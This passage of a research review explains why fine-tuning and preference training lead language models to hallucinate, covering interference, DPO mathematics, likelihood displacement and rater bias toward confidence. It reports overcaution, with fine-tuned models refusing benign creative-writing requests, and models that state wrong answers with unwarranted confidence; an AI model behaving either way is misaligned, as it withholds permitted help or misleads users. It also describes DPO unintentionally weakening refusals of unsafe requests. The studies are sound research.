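### Copying, capacity or interference?

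Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the forgetting. The model may copy the behaviour of always answering, whatever facts it has stored. It may be running out of capacity, so new facts displace old ones. Or learning a new fact may disturb stored facts about similar things, an effect they call interference.

To test these, they invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The number of facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them each time. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after the model learned a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points after it learned a million random identifiers.

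This is strong evidence against limited capacity, because the model had the same number of facts to store in both cases. The facts also held little information. Picking one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such choices would fit in roughly a megabyte, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues then replaced one or two parts of each invented name with random characters to make names of intermediate similarity to real cities. On a scale where 1 means identical in direction, the similarity between the base model's internal representations of these names and those of real cities was 0.45 for random identifiers, 0.58 and 0.64 for the intermediate names, and 0.71 for the fully name-like ones. After training on 10,000 facts of each type, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points respectively.

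They explain this with a model of memory in which each subject's internal representation acts as a key to its answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of any answer y to the question of where Milan is by:

η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ρ

- **η** is the learning rate, the size of each training step.
- **⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩** measures how far a step towards "Greece" also favours answer y. Each u is the direction in the model that corresponds to an answer, and ū is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts.
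- **ρ** is the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan.

If the overlap is large, "Greece" gains on "Italy" as an answer for Milan. The disturbances from many new facts accumulate, and if they exceed the initial lead of "Italy", the model no longer gives it as the answer. Less firmly learned facts start with a smaller lead, which would explain why they are affected more.

The theory correctly predicts the order of the results but not their size. It models the accumulated disturbance as depending on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap. Given the measured similarities, a million random identifiers should do about as much damage as 400,000 name-like places, but they did less damage than 10,000 name-like places did. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative, and the similarity measure may include features that all representations share,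 which would exaggerate the overlap for random identifiers.

Kaplan and colleagues also take the result as evidence against copied behaviour, because the model practised answering equally often with both kinds of name. However, a string like Loc_fcfb46ee looks nothing like an ordinary place name, so a model could learn to guess a country for such strings and still treat real names as before. Habits learned from realistic names would carry over more easily to real places, so copying could produce some of the same pattern.

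Copying does not easily explain why a model would lose facts it knew well. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, models fell back on the blind guess for unfamiliar questions but still did well on familiar ones. A loss of 15 points, or 40 in the most extreme test by Gekhman and colleagues, suggests that fine-tuning affected the stored facts or the model's access to them. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) mentions a possible link between the two explanations. It cites work by Ghosal and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts could weaken the cues specific to a subject, so that a model gave a generic answer even when it had stored the right one.

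Gekhman and colleagues favour copying because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of questions. After learning the locations of places it did not know, the model also got worse at saying who founded a company. The damage was much smaller for kinds of questions that were not in the training data, where the penalty for learning unknown facts in their equation shrinks from 8.3 to 3.0. We would expect this drop if interference were the cause, since company names have less in common with place names than place names have with each other. But the benefit from known facts also shrinks by more than half, so the comparison does not settle whether copying or interference is responsible.

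Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning. This excludes an invented birthday for someone the model never read about, because the model had no correct answer to lose. Kang and colleagues study questions of that kind. Interference better explains lost facts, while the blind guess better explains made-up answers about unfamiliar people. So there is little reason to expect self-distillation to reduce made-up answers, since it keeps the model close to a copy trained only on questions it could answer, with no examples of abstention.

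### Training on what the model already knows

If unfamiliar examples cause these errors, developers could avoid them by training on responses that match the base model's knowledge, such as ones the model writes itself. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with biographies. When Llama 2 7B could look up documents as it wrote, 55.4% of its facts were correct, compared with 39.1% without them. Training on the more accurate, document-based biographies produced a slightly less accurate model (35.7%) than training on the unaided ones (37.9%), although a gap of 2.2 points on 183 test biographies could easily be chance.

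The larger Llama 2 70B gave clearer results. Its biographies were 53.1% correct before fine-tuning and 44.7% correct after SFT on responses written by people. Lin and colleagues then replaced the human responses to factual prompts with the model's own, keeping the human ones for prompts such as story requests, and the score rose to 49.5%. Training on human responses alone had made the model write more. The average number of correct facts per biography rose from 15.3 before fine-tuning to 21.1, but the number of wrong ones nearly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8. With the model's own responses to factual prompts, the averages were 19.9 correct facts and 19.5 wrong ones. On FAVA, a set of mixed factual prompts, the change made no real difference (54.4% and 54.2%).

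A model's own responses also contain its mistakes. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from human-written responses and tests each claim separately, using a method called Recall Rewrite. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, splits a response into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

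Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B base model on 3,468 examples and asked it for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. An automatic checker compared each claim with the person's page. They also retested FLAME and an earlier method, UNIT_cut, which removes claims that the base model gives low probability. The last row shows Alibaba's fully post-trained version of the model.

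| Training | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT_cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Qwen 3 Instruct | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of claims that were supported by about 20 points, but the model refused half of the requests and made about half as many supported claims. Unsupported claims, inferred from the table, fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. The biographies it did write averaged about 10 supported claims each, the same as after standard SFT, while unsupported claims fell from 18 to 8 per biography.

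Some of this improvement comes from the model refusing to answer about the hardest people, because the supported share leaves out refusals. Becker and colleagues found that the model refused almost only where standard SFT had produced hallucinations. But refusals cannot explain all of the improvement, because UNIT_cut gained 9 points with only three refusals. FLAME, by contrast, did no better than standard SFT, which suggests that a model's unchecked output does not reliably show which facts it has learned.

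Qwen 3 Instruct refused about as often as the Recall Rewrite model but made more than twice as many supported claims. A model can therefore decline many requests and still write detailed biographies when it answers. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 Instruct on far more data and in more stages. Becker and colleagues could not control either factor, so we can't tell from this comparison which one made the difference.

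To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. All the factual claims in the first set's answers were known to the base model, compared with half in the second and none in the third. The resulting models refused to write 214, 13 and 4 of the 500 biographies, respectively, and 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of their claims were supported.

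This matches the control experiment with randomly placed "I don't know" responses. All three models had seen the same number of refusals, but only one had not also seen unknown claims stated as fact. Raising the share of unknown claims from half to all made almost no difference, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship for short answers. Perhaps a moderate number of unknown claims is enough to teach a model to state things it does not know. The answers with no known claims were also shorter, which may have hidden some of the effect.

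Recall Rewrite makes models more cautious in general. The model refused questions about invented concepts 66% of the time, compared with 44% after standard SFT. But more of its refusals were unwarranted. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing. Average scores on coding, mathematics and other general tests fell by less than a point.

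The method also takes a lot of work, since every claim must be tested repeatedly. Xu and colleagues leave the examples unchanged and instead penalize the model during training when it becomes very confident in a claim marked as poorly supported. They report better scores on factual tests, but those tests gave the model documents to draw on, so the scores are weak evidence of how it handles facts it has to recall.

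Later stages of training can also teach a model to refuse. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers have published versions from each stage. After SFT, it refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After preference fine-tuning with DPO, it refused to write 200, and the share of supported claims rose to 45.7%. On WildHalu, a broader test covering 500 people, places and other subjects, refusals rose only from 7 to 25, and the share of supported claims fell from 77.9% to 76.6%.

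## Why does preference training leave rare cases loosely constrained?

In the OLMo tests, DPO made the model refuse many more requests for biographies but hardly changed its accuracy on a broader range of subjects. Preference fine-tuning can evidently affect one kind of factual prompt much more than another. The mathematics of the method helps explain why by showing which parts of a model's behaviour the training controls and which it leaves unchanged.

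### The objective and its ideal solution

Preference fine-tuning looks for the model π that maximises:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- **Reward**, written r(x, y), is a number for how much the judges like response y to prompt x.
- **π_ref** is the reference model.
- **KL(π ‖ π_ref)**, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the new model gives.
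- **β** sets the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution, which Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, take as the target of training:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The ideal model therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. For any two responses a and b, the odds of a against b change by a factor of exp((r(a) − r(b))/β), so they stay the same if the rewards are equal. Judges who cannot tell a true birthday from a false one will reward them equally on average, and the ideal model will then give true and false dates in the same ratio as the reference model.

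Suppose the reference model is asked for an obscure person's birthday. It gives the right date 2% of the time, abstains 3% and gives a wrong date 95%. With β = 1, the ideal solution depends on the rewards as follows.

| Rewards | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (reference model) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| Abstaining earns 1 less than any date | 2.0% | 1.1% | 96.8% |
| Abstaining earns 4 more than any date | 0.8% | 62.8% | 36.4% |
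| The right date earns 4 more than anything else | 52.7% | 1.4% | 45.9% |

In the first three rows, wrong dates outnumber right ones by 47.5 to 1. Rewarding abstention removes most of the wrong answers and the same proportion of the right ones. The ratio improves only in the last row, which requires a judge who knows the birthday.

Developers usually choose a much smaller β, and Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about 22,000. If the reward for abstaining were 1 higher than for giving a date, the ideal model would give a wrong date about once in 700 responses. If it were 1 lower, the model would abstain about once in 700,000. A small but consistent bias in the reward can therefore almost completely determine whether a model guesses or abstains.

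This solution does not depend on how common a prompt is. The objective is an average over prompts, so a prompt's frequency multiplies its reward and its KL penalty equally, leaving the best response probabilities unchanged. With a perfect reward, unlimited data and a model that could set its probabilities for each prompt separately, training would handle a one-in-a-million prompt as well as the most common one. In practice, the comparisons are limited, the reward has errors, and all prompts share the same model parameters.

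### What the comparisons leave out

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons, and one type of prompt makes up one in a million of the requests from which they come. The probability that this type never appears is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

The developer would need about 3 million comparisons for a 95% chance of including it even once.

One prompt type this rare hardly matters to a chatbot's users, but there may be a great many such types. If 50,000 types each had this frequency, they would make up 5% of all requests. The preference data would contain about 5,000 comparisons about them, but about 45,000 of the types would not appear at all. Birthdays missing from pretraining text are an example of the same problem at an earlier stage of training.

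A comparison may also provide no useful information about the prompt it covers. If the two responses come from the reference model in the birthday example, both give wrong dates 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). A right date appears with a wrong one in 3.8% of pairs, and an abstention with a date in 5.8%. In most pairs, then, the judges see two wrong dates and may choose the response that is better written.

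Judges are inconsistent as well. Preference methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing a over b is:

exp(r(a)) ÷ (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, judges choose it 73% of the time, so a single comparison would favour the worse response more than a quarter of the time. For a common type of prompt, hundreds of other comparisons correct the mistake, but for a rare type there may be no other comparisons.

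### What the DPO loss leaves open

DPO does without a reward model by rearranging the ideal solution to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss for a comparison is:

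−ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The bracket contains two log-ratios, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected response. Each compares the response's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the reference model. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it falls whenever the preferred response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, even if both probabilities fall.

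Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 0.40 each, which leaves 0.20 for all other responses. The table shows two possible results of training with β = 1.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Result A | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Result B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

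The two results have the same loss because the preferred response is now four times as likely as the rejected one in both. But in result B, the model gives the preferred response half as often as before, and three-quarters of the time it gives a response that no judge compared.

Falls like this are common. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, cite six earlier papers in which the probabilities of both responses fell during training. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

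### Why preferred responses become less likely

One explanation is how models compute probabilities. A model gives each possible next token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by their sum. When training makes one token less likely, it lowers that token's score and raises the score of each other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of those gains the most.

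Suppose four possible answers have probabilities of 80%, 10%, 8% and 2%, and training pushes down the 2% answer. After one large step (a step size of 1 in the scores), the probabilities are about 89.7%, 5.6%, 4.4% and 0.4%. The rejected answer lost less than 2 percentage points, but the leading answer gained almost 10, mostly taken from the two answers in the middle. If one of those two was the preferred answer, it has become much less likely.

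Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They show that it is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs, as pretrained models usually do, and when the rejected response was already unlikely, as is often the case when a person or a different model wrote it. They tracked responses similar to the preferred and rejected ones, and none became more likely during DPO. The preferred response's probability also fell further during DPO if the model had first gone through more supervised fine-tuning.

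For an unfamiliar birthday, the model's leading answer is probably wrong, so squeezing could well make a wrong date more likely. Squeezing might also help explain why Huang and colleagues found many more wrong answers with at least 95% confidence after post-training, but their before-and-after comparison cannot separate squeezing from the other effects of post-training.

The proof of the squeezing effect covers a simple classifier with fixed internal features and considers only the downward push on the rejected response. DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If each response is a single token, the two pushes cancel for every other token's score, and in this simple setting the preferred token always becomes more likely. In longer responses, the pushes no longer cancel after the first token that differs, because the model is then predicting tokens in different contexts.

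Razin and colleagues found that the probability of a preferred response can fall sharply even when the response is a single token. They first trained each model to give the preferred word when asked whether it agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on just one prompt. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, training to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained included "No" and "Never". When the two words were opposites, as with "Yes" over "No", the probability of the preferred word also fell, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

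Their explanation is that training also changes the model's internal representation of the prompt, a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, and the model scores the token by taking the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

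In an invented example, each word is represented by a list of two numbers. "No" is (−3, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (3, 2). "No" minus "Never" is (0, 2), because the first number, which separates negative words from positive ones, cancels out. A step in this direction raises the score of "No" by 2 units and the score of "Yes" by 4. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" therefore also makes it produce "Yes" more often.

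For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term is their inner product and the second is the squared length of H⁺. A higher score means the two responses are more similar and, according to the theory, the fall is larger.

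To test the theory, they ranked the comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 taken from five points in the ranking. Groups with higher scores always produced larger falls in the likelihood of preferred responses, while in the lowest-scoring groups that likelihood rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls. The theory makes the strong simplification that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, so this experimental support is important.

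The same team also showed that displacement can weaken a behaviour that training was meant to strengthen. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to prefer refusing, the share of a set of unsafe requests that it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the share fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and the probability moved to answers that complied. Training only on the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals instead.

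Abstentions could be vulnerable in the same way. If judges prefer "I don't know her birthday" to "I'm not sure when she was born", DPO on that pair might make an invented date more likely. None of these studies tested this with factual questions, and the OLMo result shows that DPO can also produce many more refusals. The effect probably depends on whether abstentions are mostly paired with answers or with other abstentions in the training data.

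Work in 2026 has refined the account of squeezing. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, split the gap between a model's probabilities and the training target into separate directions. In each direction, one training step multiplies the gap by roughly:

1 − η × μ × λ

Here η is the step size, μ is a positive number that depends on the input, and λ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends in that direction. For preferred responses, η is positive and the gap shrinks. A downward push acts like a negative η, so the gap grows, fastest where the curvature is highest.

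Luo and colleagues reproduced squeezing in a toy problem with three classes. They trained a classifier towards class 0, then away from class 1. Class 2 lost probability along with class 1, and only class 0 gained. Their remedy computes each training step at slightly altered values of the output layer's parameters, which counteracts the growth along the sharply curved directions. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, it made preferred responses more likely and stopped the models' most confident responses from gaining probability. These tests measured how probable the responses were, and the most confident response to a question may be true or false.

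Researchers have not settled on one cause of displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to DPO's failure to normalise its implicit reward, which leaves responses outside the data unaccounted for. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence and proves a condition that any replacement must meet to prevent displacement, although meeting it may not be enough. Other remedies adjust the loss directly. DPO-Positive, an example given in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), stops the preferred response's probability from decreasing.

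Displacement seems harmless in much ordinary use. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction following and benchmark scores, presumably because many responses to those prompts are equally good. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. A question about a birthday has one correct date, so any probability that the correct answer loses is much more likely to go to a false one.

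### Coverage, and what fresh samples add

DPO in its original form trains offline on a fixed set of comparisons, and its loss has no term for responses outside that set. In RLHF, which is online, the model generates new responses during training and the reward model scores them. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that this difference matters for coverage.

They assume that the responses in the comparisons come from the reference model. Global coverage then requires a number C_glo such that, for every prompt, every response and every model that training could produce:

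π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo

Global coverage holds if the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Because there are so many possible texts of even a hundred words, this makes C_glo extremely large. Local coverage requires a similar limit only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model gives only the first two. If DPO underestimates the reward of each of those two by a small amount s, their probabilities add up to e^(−s/β) instead of 1, and the third response receives the rest. With s = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the model gives the third response 39% of the time, even though it never appeared in the data and may be terrible.

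Online training would expose the problem as soon as the model produced the third response, because the reference model gives that response zero probability, which makes its KL penalty infinite. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the trained model's KL divergence cannot exceed 2R′/β, so local coverage is enough. Ignoring constant factors, the shortfall from the ideal objective is at most C_glo × √(reward error) for DPO. For RLHF, the smaller local constant replaces C_glo in this bound.

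This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, as Song and colleagues note, a model can stay within a KL limit and still make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference model does. Real language models give every response a probability above zero, so they can approach the extreme in the counterexample but not reach it.

The more serious limitation for rare prompts is that the reward error in these theorems is an average over prompts. Suppose the average squared error is 0.01. A prompt type with a frequency of one in a million contributes its own squared error divided by a million, so the error on that type could be as large as 100 without pushing the average above 0.01. Rewards normally span a much smaller range, so the reward model could be completely wrong about such a prompt and still satisfy the theorem's assumption.

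To test their theory, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on freshly generated responses to DPO and called the result HyPO. On a summarisation task with Pythia-2.8B, the KL divergence from the reference model was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. HyPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO. The experiment supports the claim that offline training lets a model drift further from the reference model, although a summary that wins a comparison is not necessarily more accurate.

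Kim and colleagues explain why new comparisons help more than old ones. In on-policy DPO, the model answers a batch of prompts, judges compare the answers, and DPO updates the model before it answers the next batch. If good responses are rare at first, each update makes them more common, so the next batch contains more comparisons that involve them.

Let C measure how poorly the initial model covers the ideal one, R the largest possible distance between the two models' parameters, and ε the error to reach. Without constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons grows as follows:

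- **Offline:** C ÷ ε²
- **On-policy:** the larger of C × ln(R/ε) and R² ÷ ε²

With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100,000 and about 5,000. The formulas omit large constants, so only the difference in growth is meaningful. The proof also assumes a simple model whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. In the experiments on practical alignment tasks, on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and kept improving with each round.

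The result assumes that the judges' choices follow the true rewards. Kim and colleagues say that otherwise the model converges to the preferences of whoever gives the feedback. More rounds of feedback from judges who cannot check birthdays will therefore not lead the model to the right ones. The new batches also draw prompts from the same distribution. On-policy sampling improves the coverage of responses, but another 100,000 comparisons would still have a 90% chance of missing a one-in-a-million prompt.

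Sampling new responses also doesn't help if the model never produces one that deserves a reward. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) considers reinforcement learning in which a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, that prompt provides no training signal. A model that gives the right birthday 2% of the time has a 72% chance (0.98^16) of missing it in all 16 attempts.

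Supervised fine-tuning can make this worse because it keeps raising the probability of examples the model has already learned, which can lower the probability of other useful responses. Malladi and colleagues skip the examples that have improved most. On 378 programming problems, this raised the share that OLMo-3 7B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 74.7% to 78.8%, while its single-attempt success rate fell slightly, from 53.0% to 51.4%. Their experiments cover mathematics and code, so it is unknown whether the same change would keep a model able to produce rare facts in at least some attempts.

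### Does fine-tuning generalise to the missing cases?

These counts may overstate the problem, because models do not learn each prompt separately. A chatbot follows instructions that appear nowhere in its fine-tuning data. If training on common prompts also shapes its responses to rare ones, it may not matter that 90% of such datasets would miss a particular type.

Ren and Sutherland's analysis supports the first part of this objection. They break down the effect of one training step on the response to another prompt as follows:

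change in log-probabilities ≈ −η × A × K × G

- **G** is the direction in which the training example pushes the model's predictions.
- **K** measures how similar the two inputs are to the model, judged by whether they depend on the same parameters.
- **A** adjusts for the model's current probabilities.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Learning that an image shows a 4 makes the network slightly more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4, and has little effect on images that look different. Training therefore constrains responses to a rare prompt somewhat, but only through the training prompts it resembles. They suggest that this may itself cause some hallucinations, because a model could answer one question with a fact from the response to another.

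Song and colleagues tested when this kind of generalisation works. One simulation had 100 possible responses, each described by 16 numbers that determined its reward. The training data compared only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. DPO and an online method both made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average. This drop was the right outcome here, because the model had learned from the comparisons which features make a response good.

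In another simulation, 500 responses had random rewards and no shared features, so the reward of one gave no information about the reward of any other. The data covered half of the responses, but DPO still made the unseen half more likely on average.

A question about an obscure person's birthday involves both situations. The choice between giving a date and abstaining recurs across questions about many people, and a model can learn it from other examples if it can tell that the person is unfamiliar. The date itself is arbitrary, like the rewards in the second simulation, so a model cannot learn it from comparisons about other people.

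In experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues, training on some prompts changed how often a model abstained on new ones, which supports the claim that abstention generalises. So the strongest version of the counting argument, in which the reference model alone determines the response to a prompt outside the data, is wrong.

There is much less evidence about how preference training affects factual accuracy. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on general chat data. Its score rose from 65.7 to 65.8 on the MMLU exam questions and from 43.9 to 45.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. We would expect such small changes from the ideal solution if the rewards barely separate true answers from false ones. But the training changed only the network's last four layers, and neither test focuses on rare facts.

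The OLMo results are more relevant because they include obscure people, but they do not show which property of the comparisons made the model refuse more often. The coverage theorems concern idealised learners, and the displacement experiments mainly measured probabilities and refusals of unsafe requests. These theorems and experiments show how training could fail on rare facts, but not how many errors each kind of failure causes.

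Online methods may not avoid displacement either. Ren's 2025 thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several newly sampled responses to the same prompt, and describes a related effect.

A model can also generalise the wrong habit to rare prompts. On common questions, a confident answer is usually correct and more useful than "I don't know", so even well-informed judges tend to prefer it. If the model learns this preference without learning to recognise unfamiliar subjects, it will answer confidently about those too. Judges who like confidence for its own sake would strengthen the habit.

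## Does preference training reward confident wrong answers?

Judges who compare two answers about an obscure person's birthday will usually see two wrong dates, so they choose by tone, detail and length. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an annotator asked to judge answers about Australia's capital may prefer a confident sentence that names Sydney and calls it the country's most iconic city over the bare answer "Canberra". A careful judge can look up a capital, but few would find the one obituary that gives a private person's date of birth.

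A reward model's training data may contain thousands of comparisons in which the same style wins, but any one private person's birthday appears at most once. Style is therefore much easier to learn. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards that style on every subject, including those where the reward model cannot detect errors.

### What raters choose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for phrases that express certainty ("I'm 100% certain") and for hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe"). Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, hedged responses won 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than responses that expressed certainty. Raters seem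 to have disliked hedging more than they liked expressions of certainty.

These differences are small, and the responses in a pair also differed in content. People who hedge often know less, so some hedged responses may have lost because they were worse.

A plain statement can mislead people without expressing confidence. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people each saw 106 questions about little-known capitals, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the system nearly 90% of the time, whether the opening expressed certainty or was plain. When the opening expressed uncertainty, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

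Another 25 people saw full answers and learned after each question whether they had chosen well. When the system expressed certainty about a wrong answer, participants relied on it 73% of the time. People who judge preference data presumably do no better with facts they cannot check.

### What reward models score

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the same four datasets. They gave it questions about capitals, each followed only by the opening of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean judges choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The human preference was far weaker, so the reward model seems to have exaggerated it. But an opening with no answer is unlike most training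 data, so the exact scores may mean little.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a better controlled test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and compared two copies of each response. One copy had an added line stating a random confidence from 7 to 10 on a 0-to-10 scale, and the other stated a random confidence from 0 to 3. Both a standard reward model and a DPO model, whose probabilities imply a reward, consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for responses that the original judges had rejected.

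When Leng and colleagues added a low confidence score to the better response and a high one to the worse, reward models scored the worse response higher much more often than they did without the added numbers. The answers had not changed, so the added numbers must have caused the difference. But ordinary preference data seldom contain such numbers, so the test shows more about how reward models extrapolate than about what they learned directly from raters.

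### Confidence and calibration after training

The language models change in the direction these scores suggest. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one after SFT and one after RLHF. The base and SFT versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF version did the opposite. LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions. Leng and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B and Tulu-2-7B stated a wider range of confidence levels before preference fine-tuning and mostly high ones after it.

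Higher confidence is a problem only if accuracy does not rise to match. Leng and colleagues write that standard RLHF makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. They tested Llama-3-8B on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. RLHF reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy in 9 of these 12 comparisons and raised accuracy in 10. For Mistral-7B without reasoning, the gap grew in five of six comparisons, but by less than 2 percentage points.

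On school mathematics problems with reasoning, RLHF raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 74%, and the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 44 points to 26. If the model was always overconfident, adding the gap to its accuracy gives its average stated confidence, which was about 99% before RLHF and nearly 100% after. Its calibration improved because it solved more problems, and it was already almost maximally confident before RLHF.

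The probabilities a model assigns to its answers are a different measure. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities were less well calibrated after post-training, and Huang and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration in newer but much smaller open models. Outsiders can't easily repeat such comparisons on the leading commercial models, because their makers seldom release the versions from before post-training.

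The ideal solution in the previous section shows how this loss can occur even if judges don't prefer confident answers. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and on questions like this the first is right 60% of the time and the second is right the other 40%, so the model is well calibrated. Now suppose judges find the first answer slightly more natural, so its reward is 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, its odds increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 92%, but it is still right only 60% of the time. Sampled responses are now right 58% of the time, up from 52%, so training has improved accuracy but badly damaged calibration.

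Leng and colleagues tried to correct the bias by changing the reward. One of their methods first scores the response without its confidence statement, then adjusts that score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

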